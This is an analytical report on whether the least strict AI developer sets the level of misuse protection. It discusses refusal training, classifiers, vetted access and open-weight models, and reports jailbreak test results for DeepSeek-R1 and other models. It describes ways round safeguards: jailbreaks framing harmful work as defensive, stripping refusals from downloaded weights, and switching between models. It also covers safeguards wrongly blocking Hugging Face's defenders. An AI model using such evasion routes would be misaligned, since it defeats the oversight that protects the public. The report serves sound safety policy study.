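# How far the most permissive AI developer limits the protection that other developers' refusals give

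## Refusals, access and the developers that control them

Most companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for malicious software or a chemical weapon. Many also screen what users send and close the accounts of people who seem dangerous. Some companies are stricter than others, and a person who is refused by one model can try another. One argument is that the strict companies' limits therefore protect the public only as well as the least strict company allows.

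In July 2026 the staff of Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a popular site for sharing AI models, used AI to reconstruct an attack on the company's systems. A swarm of AI agents had broken in over a weekend, and the staff had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading models through commercial services. It contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published for anyone to download. They ran it on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The blocked models included Claude Opus and Claude Fable, both from the American company Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and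 can lack oversight*.

The case is a slightly awkward illustration because the safeguards blocked the victims. GLM-5.2's help harmed nobody, and Hugging Face adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But the safeguards had no way to distinguish a defender from an attacker. An intruder who sent similar commands for the opposite purpose would probably have been blocked too, and could also have downloaded GLM-5.2.

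### How a model comes to refuse

A model refuses when it declines to help with a request, a behaviour it learns in training. Training usually runs in stages. In the first, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until the predictions improve. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a dangerous recipe, and little in this stage teaches it to decline anything.

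The developer then shows the model example conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely. In a further stage, the model typically produces several answers to the same request, and human raters or another model score them against the developer's rules. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the rules call for help with chemistry homework but not with explosives, training rewards the model for helping with the first and refusing the second. Developers with different rules therefore get different models from the same procedure.

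Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests. The model responds to the wording and context of each request rather than looking up a list of forbidden subjects, and it makes errors both ways. It refuses some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and answers some harmful requests that look innocent. A jailbreak is a prompt written to cause the second kind of error, so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Reuters reported in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, published by CNA, that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches persuaded models that the work was legitimate and defensive. Refusal training also tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place, so a successful jailbreak can reach whatever the model learned in the first stage of training.

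Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that most models go through some safety training of this sort, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Developers differ mainly in which requests they train a model to decline and how well the training withstands attempts to get around it.

Refusals are hardest to get right in agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps using tools. The model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, and it may continue for hours. Each step can look harmless on its own. Searching a program for flaws, for example, is the first step in both repairing it and breaking into it. In the July incident, both the intrusion and the investigation were agentic tasks. The intruding agents took many thousands of small actions from short-lived, isolated computing environments, and Hugging Face used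 its own agents to work through the record of those actions.

### Safeguards outside the model

In addition to refusals, developers use system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model itself. The kind users encounter most often is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests for risky subjects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to screen for certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. The technology site VKTR reported that an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles flagged requests and that the user sees a notice of the change.

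Anthropic tuned these classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* puts the average at under 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, so it is a poor guide to the rate for a security team, nearly all of whose work falls within a flagged subject. Hugging Face's staff were in that position in July. Their account refers to the providers' "safety guardrails", which could mean that the models declined, that a classifier stopped the request before an answer came back, or both.

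A company that keeps records of use can monitor them for patterns across weeks of individually unremarkable requests, and can then ban or report the account. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. Monitoring often comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can stop later ones and creates a risk of exposure for the user.

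Under vetted access, developers loosen the limits for people who can show who they are and what they want the model for. Anthropic offers what it calls "the same underlying model" under two names, Fable and Mythos, in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all customers and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards, and organisations must pass a verification programme to use it. OpenAI's comparable scheme, Daybreak, gives verified security specialists tools with fewer restrictions, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

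Such schemes work only if the right people enrol before they need help. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme in July, but GLM-5.2 had already analysed the logs by the time OpenAI announced this. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, nonetheless saw the incident as a reason to expand vetted access rather than weaken safeguards. He told Reuters, in the report that CNA carried, that American developers should move from a single refusal layer for everyone toward "controlled capability allocation".

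Testers need to distinguish refusals from system-level safeguards, since a model can look strict or lax depending on which of them is switched on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It tested the American models' capabilities on versions without system-level safeguards but with the trained refusals active, and tested how well the safeguards worked on the public versions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in both cases, and cautioned that results might have differed on Z.ai's own service.

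### Hosted and open-weight release

That caution points to a difference in how companies release their models. A hosted model is one that people can reach only through a service that the developer or another company runs. The weights stay on the provider's servers, every request passes through them, and the user sees only the answers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. ("Open source" properly means more than this, since it covers the training data and code too, which most developers of open-weight models keep to themselves.)

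The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards at any time, and the change takes effect at the next request. It can do this without retraining the model, as OpenAI did when it admitted Hugging Face to its programme and so changed what one customer could do with existing models. Developers make broader changes when they release new versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 with tighter default limits on cybersecurity requests, after its own tests showed that the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company concedes the limits hinder some legitimate research. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had moved in the other direction on legitimate requests with Fable 5.2. It claims that this version triggers about 55% fewer blocks on such requests than the previous one,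 according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the developers' own announcements.

A developer can also withdraw a hosted model. aicentral points out in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* that when Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application that depended on them had to move to another model or stop working. Organisations that ran downloaded weights on their own machines did not face this risk.

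A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. The weights are a file, often several hundred gigabytes in size, and the developer cannot control the copies. It can take down the download page or publish a successor with firmer refusals, but the old file still works, and anyone who has it can keep using it. The file also does not include the developer's classifiers, account records or identity checks. The person running the model may add their own safeguards, but someone with a harmful purpose has no reason to.

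An open-weight model's refusals come with the downloaded file because training builds them into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can alter them. People have found ways to remove the refusals while keeping much of the model's ability. According to CAISI, users who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". CBS News also reported that Hugging Face had more than 8,000 models with their refusals removed. That number comes from a search on the site, so it probably includes many duplicates and small models, but it shows that the practice is common.

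Cappos's verdict applies best to a determined user with suitable hardware, which is expensive for the larger models. Meta says its open-weight Muse Spark Open will run on two linked Apple desktop computers of the most powerful type, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Many people therefore use open-weight models through a hosting service. Google and Amazon, for instance, both offer Muse Spark Open on their cloud platforms. Customers of these services get the model's original refusals, unless the host has altered them, and any system-level safeguards the host has added. The protection around an open-weight model therefore depends on the host as well as the developer, and it can differ considerably between two hosts of the same weights.

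Open weights have advantages unrelated to evading safeguards. They tend to cost less to use, and users can adapt them and keep sensitive data on their own systems. Keeping data in-house mattered to Hugging Face in July because its log contained references to stolen credentials. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need access to AI as capable as the attackers' AI.

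### The developers in late 2026

Twelve companies matter most for comparing strict and permissive models. The table lists each company's strongest model or model family as of November 2026.

| Developer | Strongest model or family | How the developer releases it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hosted; separate open-weight line, gpt-oss |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Hosted; Mythos for verified organisations only |
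| Google (US) | Gemini 4 family | Hosted; separate open-weight line, Gemma |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder | Hosted; Muse Spark Open is open-weight |
| xAI (US), also called SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | Probably hosted, like earlier Grok flagships |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 family | Open-weight |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | Hosted; other Qwen models are open-weight |
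| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | Open-weight |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3, successor to GLM-5.2 | Open-weight |
| Tencent (China) | Hunyuan family | Mixed in past releases: some open-weight, some hosted |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open-weight |

Among the strongest models, American companies mostly keep their weights private and Chinese companies mostly release theirs, but there are exceptions. TecAdmin lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out on 16 November, as closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, as an open-weight challenger to the Chinese models. Several companies have both closed and open-weight models, and they usually keep the best one on their own servers and publish a weaker one.

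Meta has changed its policy on open weights more than once. It published the weights of its Llama models for years, then moved away from this in April 2026 with Muse Spark. In October it announced the closed Muse Wonder and, three days later, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief of AI, called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date", according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Meta can still publish Muse Wonder's weights later, but it cannot withdraw Muse Spark Open from people who have already downloaded it.

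## The argument that the most permissive developer sets the level of protection

The twelve companies set their limits separately, but a person with a harmful aim can choose among all their models. Each model has a barrier, which is the effort, money and skill needed to get harmful help from it, plus the risk of getting caught. A permissive developer is one whose model has a lower barrier than rival models. A developer can be permissive without wanting to help criminals, for instance because it spent little on safeguards or published weights from which other people strip the refusals.

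The argument about permissive developers has five premises:

1. At least one developer is more permissive than the others.
2. Its model can do the harmful task in question.
3. The would-be misuser can reach that model.
4. People whom stricter models refuse switch to it.
5. Nothing else stops them.

If all five hold, stricter refusals at other developers add no protection against that task.

The conclusion applies to one task at a time. A permissive model may write convincing fraudulent emails and still be useless for designing a pathogen, so the argument would hold for the emails but not for the pathogen. Some protection can remain even where the argument holds. If misusing the most permissive model takes a week of work, that work still deters people unwilling to do it. According to the argument, extra strictness by other developers does not add to this deterrence.

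Premise 5 is the easiest to misread. If a permissive model gives someone a recipe for a poison but the person cannot buy the ingredients, no harm follows. The strict developers' refusals did not prevent that harm, because the person would have lacked the ingredients anyway. An outside obstacle supports the case for strict refusals only when the obstacle depends on them. Account monitoring can lead to such an obstacle. If a strict developer reports the person who asked, the police may step in before another model has given much help.

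| Premise | What would defeat it | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A developer is more permissive | Developers of comparable models all refuse about equally well | "How permissive DeepSeek-R1 was, and how permissiveness is measured" |
| 2. Its model can do the task | The permissive model fails where stricter models would succeed | "Whether a permissive model is as capable as the restricted ones" |
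| 3. The user can reach it | Hardware costs, missing skills or a legal ban keep the user away | "Whether people with harmful aims switch to a permissive model"; for bans, "Whether national law can bind the most permissive developer" |
| 4. Refused users switch | Many give up after a refusal | "Whether people with harmful aims switch to a permissive model" |
| 5. Nothing else stops them | Monitoring, missing materials or the target's defences stop them | "Whether people with harmful aims switch to a permissive model" |

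### Who has made the argument

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They expected some developers to release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse, and cited Mistral, which had published some model weights without them. They wrote that more permissive regimes would probably remain even if some countries required safeguards. They also expected the number of developers to grow as costs fell. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained an estimated 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

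Their answer was to work on what happens after a capability has spread, which in effect means making premise 5 false. For example, a company can defend against AI-written phishing emails, whichever model wrote them, by training its staff to recognise them and limiting how many employees have access to sensitive files.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) applies similar reasoning to computer security. It argues that access controls fail once capable models are widely available, because people can leak, copy or independently rebuild even a restricted model. Restricting individual deployments then "does little to prevent misuse at the system level".

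The testing organisation FAR.AI has made the argument most directly, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers compared four American flagship models and found that the cost of breaking their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. They warned that terrorists whom one model stops "could potentially shop around" for another. They found many widely effective jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A capable model with weak safeguards therefore need not be Chinese or open-weight. The Canadian Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found a similar spread with different tests. The share of adversarial attempts that drew a harmful response ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two-thirds on the most permissive.

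These results support premise 1 but are not evidence for premise 4, so the qualifier "potentially" is right for now. Both groups tested models and did not follow any misusers from one model to another.

People who accept much of the argument do not necessarily want strict developers to become more permissive. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all leading developers, and say developers could meet it with defences several companies already use. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to safeguards.

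### The lowest barrier among capable models

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let C_j be the capability of model j and B_j its barrier, and suppose that a task needs capability c. The floor for that task, F(c), is the lowest barrier among the models that can do it:

F(c) = min { B_j : C_j ≥ c }

The condition after the colon restricts the comparison to models with enough capability. If no model has enough, the set is empty and nobody can get this help from AI at all. (The Media Ecosystem Observatory uses "safety floor" differently, for the baseline that an app inherits from the one model underneath it.)

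In an example with invented scores, Model A is the strictest, with a capability of 90 and a barrier of 100. Model B has a capability of 80 and a barrier of 40. Model C is the most permissive, with a capability of 70 and a barrier of 2. All three can do a task that needs a capability of 60, so a misuser would pick C and the floor is 2. C can't do a task that needs 75, so the misuser would pick B and the floor is 40. Only A can do a task that needs 85, so the floor is 100.

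| Situation | Floor for a task needing 60 | Floor for a task needing 75 | Floor for a task needing 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 40 | 100 |
| A doubles its barrier to 200 | 2 | 40 | 200 |
| C raises its barrier to 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| C's capability rises to 80 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

Doubling A's barrier doubles the protection for the hardest task but adds none for the two easier ones. The argument is therefore strongest against safeguards on tasks that many models can already do, and weakest against safeguards on the most advanced models, where a developer may have no competitor whose model can do the task.

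If C's developer raises its barrier from 2 to 40, the floor for the easiest task rises twentyfold. This increase is much smaller than A's, but it adds more protection for that task because C had the lowest barrier. Raising C's barrier above 40 would add no further protection unless B's developer also raised its barrier, since misusers would otherwise choose B.

In the last row, which is perhaps the most worrying, C's developer improves its model without changing the safeguards, and the floor for the middle task drops from 40 to 2. B's safeguards now protect nobody on any task, because C can do everything B can at a lower barrier. A's safeguards still protect people on the hardest task, but only until C or some other permissive model reaches 85. A strict developer's refusals can have their full effect only during the lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted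 model and its appearance in a permissive one.

The formula also implies that a permissive new model may lower a floor and a strict one will leave it unchanged, but neither can raise it. More developers therefore mean more chances for the floor to fall, as Bernardi and colleagues feared.

Real models do not have a single capability score. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. The barrier also varies from person to person. Someone without the hardware or skill to alter an open-weight model may find it easier to jailbreak a hosted one. Strictly, then, each kind of user has a separate floor for each task. Misusers can also turn to textbooks, search engines or hired criminals. If one of those is easier still, even C makes little difference, so the marginal risk of a release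 (the risk it adds to what people can already do) matters as well as its permissiveness.

### When only some users switch

The formula assumes that every misuser finds the capable model that is easiest to misuse. Suppose instead that 100 people want help with a harmful task. Sixty of them try one strict model and give up if it refuses. The other 40 keep searching until some model helps them. If the strict model stops 90% of the people who rely on it alone, it stops 54 of the 60, while the other 40 still get help.

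The strict model therefore stops 54 people. It would have stopped 90 if nobody had switched and none if everyone had. In general, if N people want the help, a share s of them switch, and the strict model stops a share r of the rest, then it stops N × (1 − s) × r people. The strong conclusion, that stricter refusals add nothing, requires s to be 1. With s at 0.4, raising r from 90% to 99% would stop about five more people. Even a perfect model could stop only 60, and stopping any of the other 40 would take a higher barrier at the permissive developer or protection from outside AI.

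But counting people may overstate the protection the strict model gives, because the people who search hardest may also be the most dangerous. Suppose each of the 40 searchers would do ten units of harm and each of the others would do one. The group could then do 460 units of harm, and the strict model would prevent only 54 of them, or about 12%, even though it would stop more than half the people.

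Commey makes this kind of distinction central to a mathematical model of when developers should publish weights. The model separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunistic misusers and from defenders. Each sophisticated adversary has several routes to a substitute for a withheld AI model, including theft, a foreign release and copying a hosted model's behaviour from its answers. The adversary waits only as long as the fastest route takes, so this is again a minimum, but over times rather than barriers. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time and the routes are independent, the overall rate of obtaining a substitute is the sum of the routes' rates.

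In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a combined rate of 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years and a 61% chance of finding one within the first year. If substitutes arrive at rate λ and the AI model is worth q to its user, publishing the weights immediately adds an expected q × e^(−λt) at time t. After one year, sophisticated adversaries gain only 39% of q, since they would probably have found something similar anyway. Opportunistic misusers have a rate near zero, so they gain almost all of q. The rates are assumed, not measured, but they illustrate how withholding a capability can do little against a state agency and still greatly reduce casual misuse.

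This objection to premise 4 is the most serious challenge to the strong conclusion. Withholding a whole model is a bigger step than refusing one request, but the same reasoning applies because the effect of either depends on whether the person can go elsewhere. Commey also allows that an open-weight model's refusals, though removable, may still deter casual misusers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly treats such safeguards as insufficient alone but valuable as one layer among several.

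Commey does not conclude from this that developers should withhold their models. Defenders often look for substitutes too, and in the baseline they find them more slowly than sophisticated adversaries do, so restriction can delay defenders more than those adversaries. Hugging Face's staff found a substitute quickly in July, but a hospital or a small charity under attack might not.

### Three related ideas

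The minimum formula resembles one used in the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did not contribute. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of such a good is the sum of individual contributions, but in a 1983 article Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described goods that follow other rules. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to that article, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the "weakest-link" rule as X = min x_i, where x_i is person i's contribution and X is the amount available to all. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall of uneven height. The wall's strength depends on its lowest point, so raising the highest stretch adds no protection.

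Hirshleifer's minimum covers every contributor, whereas the AI calculation leaves out models too weak for the task. The contributors' motives are a more important difference. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone values the good and nobody gains by contributing more than the person who contributes least. Varian therefore finds that the contributor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the result and that the others only match that person's contribution. They may all settle at an even lower level, which makes this a coordination problem. AI developers clearly do not match each other in this way, since their barriers differ a hundredfold. They presumably have private reasons to refuse, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, which remain even when their refusals add nothing to public safety.

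Hirshleifer also describes cases between a minimum and a sum. He ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_I x_I

For a pure weakest link, the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The example of 100 misusers has the same form, with a weight of 0.4 on a permissive model that stops nobody and 0.6 on a strict model that stops 90 in 100, so 54 of the misusers are stopped. In Hirshleifer's class, the weights fall as the contributions rise. The example does not quite fit that class because the strict model has the larger weight, as most of the misusers never look for another model.

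The unilateralist's curse is about how likely it is that anyone acts at all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate the step's value and may be wrong. A harmful step will be taken if just one member overestimates its value badly enough. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who introduced a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same.

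If each of N members independently has a probability p of making this mistake, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten developers who are each 10% likely to release a permissive model, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one permissive release is about 65%. With twenty such developers, it is about 88%. Real developers read the same research and watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and the true probability could be much lower for the same p.

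The curse is thus a reason to expect premise 1 to hold, but it has no bearing on whether the permissive model is capable enough or whether anyone switches to it. It also assumes that the members of a group share a goal, which fits AI companies badly, since a company may publish weights to win customers. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member become less willing to act alone as the group grows. This is sensible advice for people who share a goal, but it gives a company little reason to forgo sales.

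The curse is also a problem only if the step is bad overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that the paper's own authors concede the historical record does not support their case against acting alone. The argument about permissive developers does not depend on this dispute, because an open-weight release may do far more good than harm and still set the level of protection for one dangerous task.

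In a race to the bottom, developers lower their own standards because of what their rivals do. The minimum formula applies even without such a reaction. If all three developers in the example kept their barriers fixed, A's extra strictness would still add nothing on the easier tasks. But if A's developer responds to competition by cutting its barrier from 100 to 40, the floor for the hardest task also falls to 40. C could not have caused that loss by attracting A's refused users, because C cannot do the task. A race can therefore remove protection that would remain if barriers stayed fixed.

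Anthropic has used both kinds of reasoning in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the main justification for the new version as a collective action problem. Anthropic says that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which is close to the idea behind the minimum formula. It then turns to how developers should behave, arguing that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and will not commit to following those recommendations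 unilaterally.

The company loosened a commitment about pausing development because of what its rivals might do, which critics could call a step in a race to the bottom. But a company can drop such a commitment without making its models more likely to help with an attack. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 less than five months after the change, and it was one of the two models whose safeguards did not fail.

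## How permissive DeepSeek-R1 was, and how permissiveness is measured

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It was about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, and anyone could download it. Within days, security companies reported that its refusals were easy to get round.

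Bernardi and colleagues had predicted permissive developers the year before, but R1 made the argument prominent because it seemed about as capable as the restricted models and much easier to misuse. Newer models have long since overtaken it, so it now matters mainly as a historical example. It is also useful for learning how to read refusal tests, because several groups tested it in 2025 and measured rates of harmful answers ranging from 0% to 100%.

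### The 100% result

Cisco, the American networking company, ran the best-known test with the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers used HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests often used to compare models. They picked 50 at random and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the program found one. They set the models to give their most predictable answers, used software to detect refusals, and had people check the apparent successes. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

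R1's attack success rate was 100%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, had the lowest rate at 26%, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that every model except R1 and o1-preview scored between 36% and 96%. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* gives the 96% figure for Llama.

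The Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported only the highest and lowest results, R1's 100% and o1-preview's 26%. The second most permissive model was American and failed on 48 requests where R1 failed on 50, so the full results do not show the divide between China and the United States that those two figures suggest.

A sample of 50 is too small to separate those two models. If R1's true failure rate over all of HarmBench were only 93%, it would still fail on all 50 requests in about one random sample out of 40. But the gap of 37 requests between R1 and o1-preview is much too large to be chance. R1 and Llama were the only open-weight models of the six, which might explain the results better than nationality does, though two models are too few to establish this.

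Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's own results give this little support. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, resisted best, while Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into refusals. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, calls R1's harmful answers unsurprising because the model had not had extensive safety training. DeepSeek does report some safety training, with one stage drawing on 12,000 questions about harmlessness, against 66,000 about general helpfulness.

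Cisco's article on R1 recommends that companies buy third-party products to protect their AI applications, and Cisco sells such products. That is a reason to seek confirmation from other sources, and DeepSeek itself provided some.

### Plain requests and disguised ones

Cisco measured how often R1 refused requests made with a jailbreak. That is separate from how often a model refuses requests made without one, how useful its answers are, and how the developer's hosted service differs from the downloaded weights. Calling a model "safe" or "unsafe" usually merges all four.

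For its own tests, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects that included crime, discrimination and privacy. It asked the questions plainly, then combined them with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. It tested its own models with and without the "risk control system" that screens conversations on its official service. The results for rival models include the effects of any safeguards their developers' services applied.

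| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

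On plain questions, R1's weights were only slightly more permissive than GPT-4o. Under jailbreak, R1's rate of unsafe answers more than tripled, while GPT-4o's rose by about eight percentage points. R1 handled most direct questions acceptably, so it had some safety training, but jailbreaks undid nearly all of its effect.

R1 also rejected 5.6% of the plain questions outright, compared with 50.4% for o1. Most of R1's safe answers discussed the subject and warned of the risks, which DeepSeek counted as better than a refusal. A low refusal rate does not by itself show that a model gives harmful help.

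DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate a failure rate of 86% for its own product, so that number is fairly credible. The low rates with the risk control system in place deserve more suspicion, since DeepSeek chose the questions, the jailbreaks and the grader. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found the same pattern in separate tests. It describes DeepSeek's language models as robust against direct harmful questions but "brittle" under jailbreak, and it judges R1 riskier than V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found R1 riskier than V3, but in its tests R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of direct questions.

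The refusal rate for plain requests matters for people who ask once and give up, while the rate under jailbreaks matters for people willing to look for one. The second rate is closer to the barrier that the argument is about. Neither rate matters much for someone who can remove the refusals from R1's weights.

### The downloaded weights and the hosted service

DeepSeek's risk control system checks each question against a list of keywords and sends any conversation with a match to V3, which reviews it against written safety standards. The system can then retract the conversation. By DeepSeek's figures, this cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreak from 85.9% to 4.3%, below o1's rate, but the service rejected 87% of the jailbroken questions and 27% of the plain ones.

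The same model was either the most permissive in the comparison or one of the least, depending on where it ran. DeepSeek advised developers who offered R1 to the public to build similar screening but could not force them to.

The official service may offer less protection than the 4.3% suggests, at least for later models. In 2026 FAR.AI, the organisation behind the comparison of American flagships, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger successor to R1. *Security Stress Test* reports that the researchers used only DeepSeek's official API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the hosted model, so they did not need to download anything. Their attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject they tried. DeepSeek may screen its API less than its chat website, or the attacks may have defeated the screening.

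Comparisons between a downloaded model and a hosted one can easily mislead. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent the same 1,260 unsafe requests to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The requests covered 14 subjects, from theft to terrorism, and varied in writing style and persuasive approach to resemble what ordinary users type. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%).

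But Arrieta and colleagues could not fit the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on their hardware, so they ran a 70-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek had made by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. They used an unreleased test version of o3-mini through OpenAI's service, which blocked 565 of the requests (44.8%), apparently before they reached the model. As the researchers acknowledge, their result for o3-mini therefore describes OpenAI's whole system rather than the model alone.

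Counting only the 695 requests that got past the filter, o3-mini answered 15 unsafely, or 2.2%, which is still less than a fifth of R1's rate. But the filter may have removed the requests that o3-mini would have handled worst, so 2.2% probably understates how often the model alone would answer unsafely. The original ten-to-one ratio is arguably the right one for a misuser, who would face OpenAI's filter when using o3-mini and no filter when using R1.

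### Why the results run from 0% to 100%

The 0% comes from a Chinese-language test in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), in which Zhang, Lei and colleagues put risky questions to the full R1 without automated jailbreaking. The researchers work at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, and their questions follow a safety standard that the Chinese government issued for AI services. R1 refused 67.6% of the questions, and the graders classed none of its answers as harmful.

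Those two figures are compatible because R1 could answer a question without producing harmful content. Its refusal rate was 94% for questions about "violation of values" but 32% for questions about discrimination. The harm rate also barely distinguished one model from another. It was below 2% for all of the more than ten other Chinese models in the comparison, including some small and old ones.

The 0% probably doesn't mean much. The paper prints an example in which R1 suggests ways to bring about age discrimination through culture, which many people would call harmful. The standard behind the test also covers politics. In one multiple-choice question, the expected answer is that a person who posts evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines is inciting secession. Language may matter too, since *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* found that the DeepSeek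 models produced harmful content more readily in English than in Chinese.

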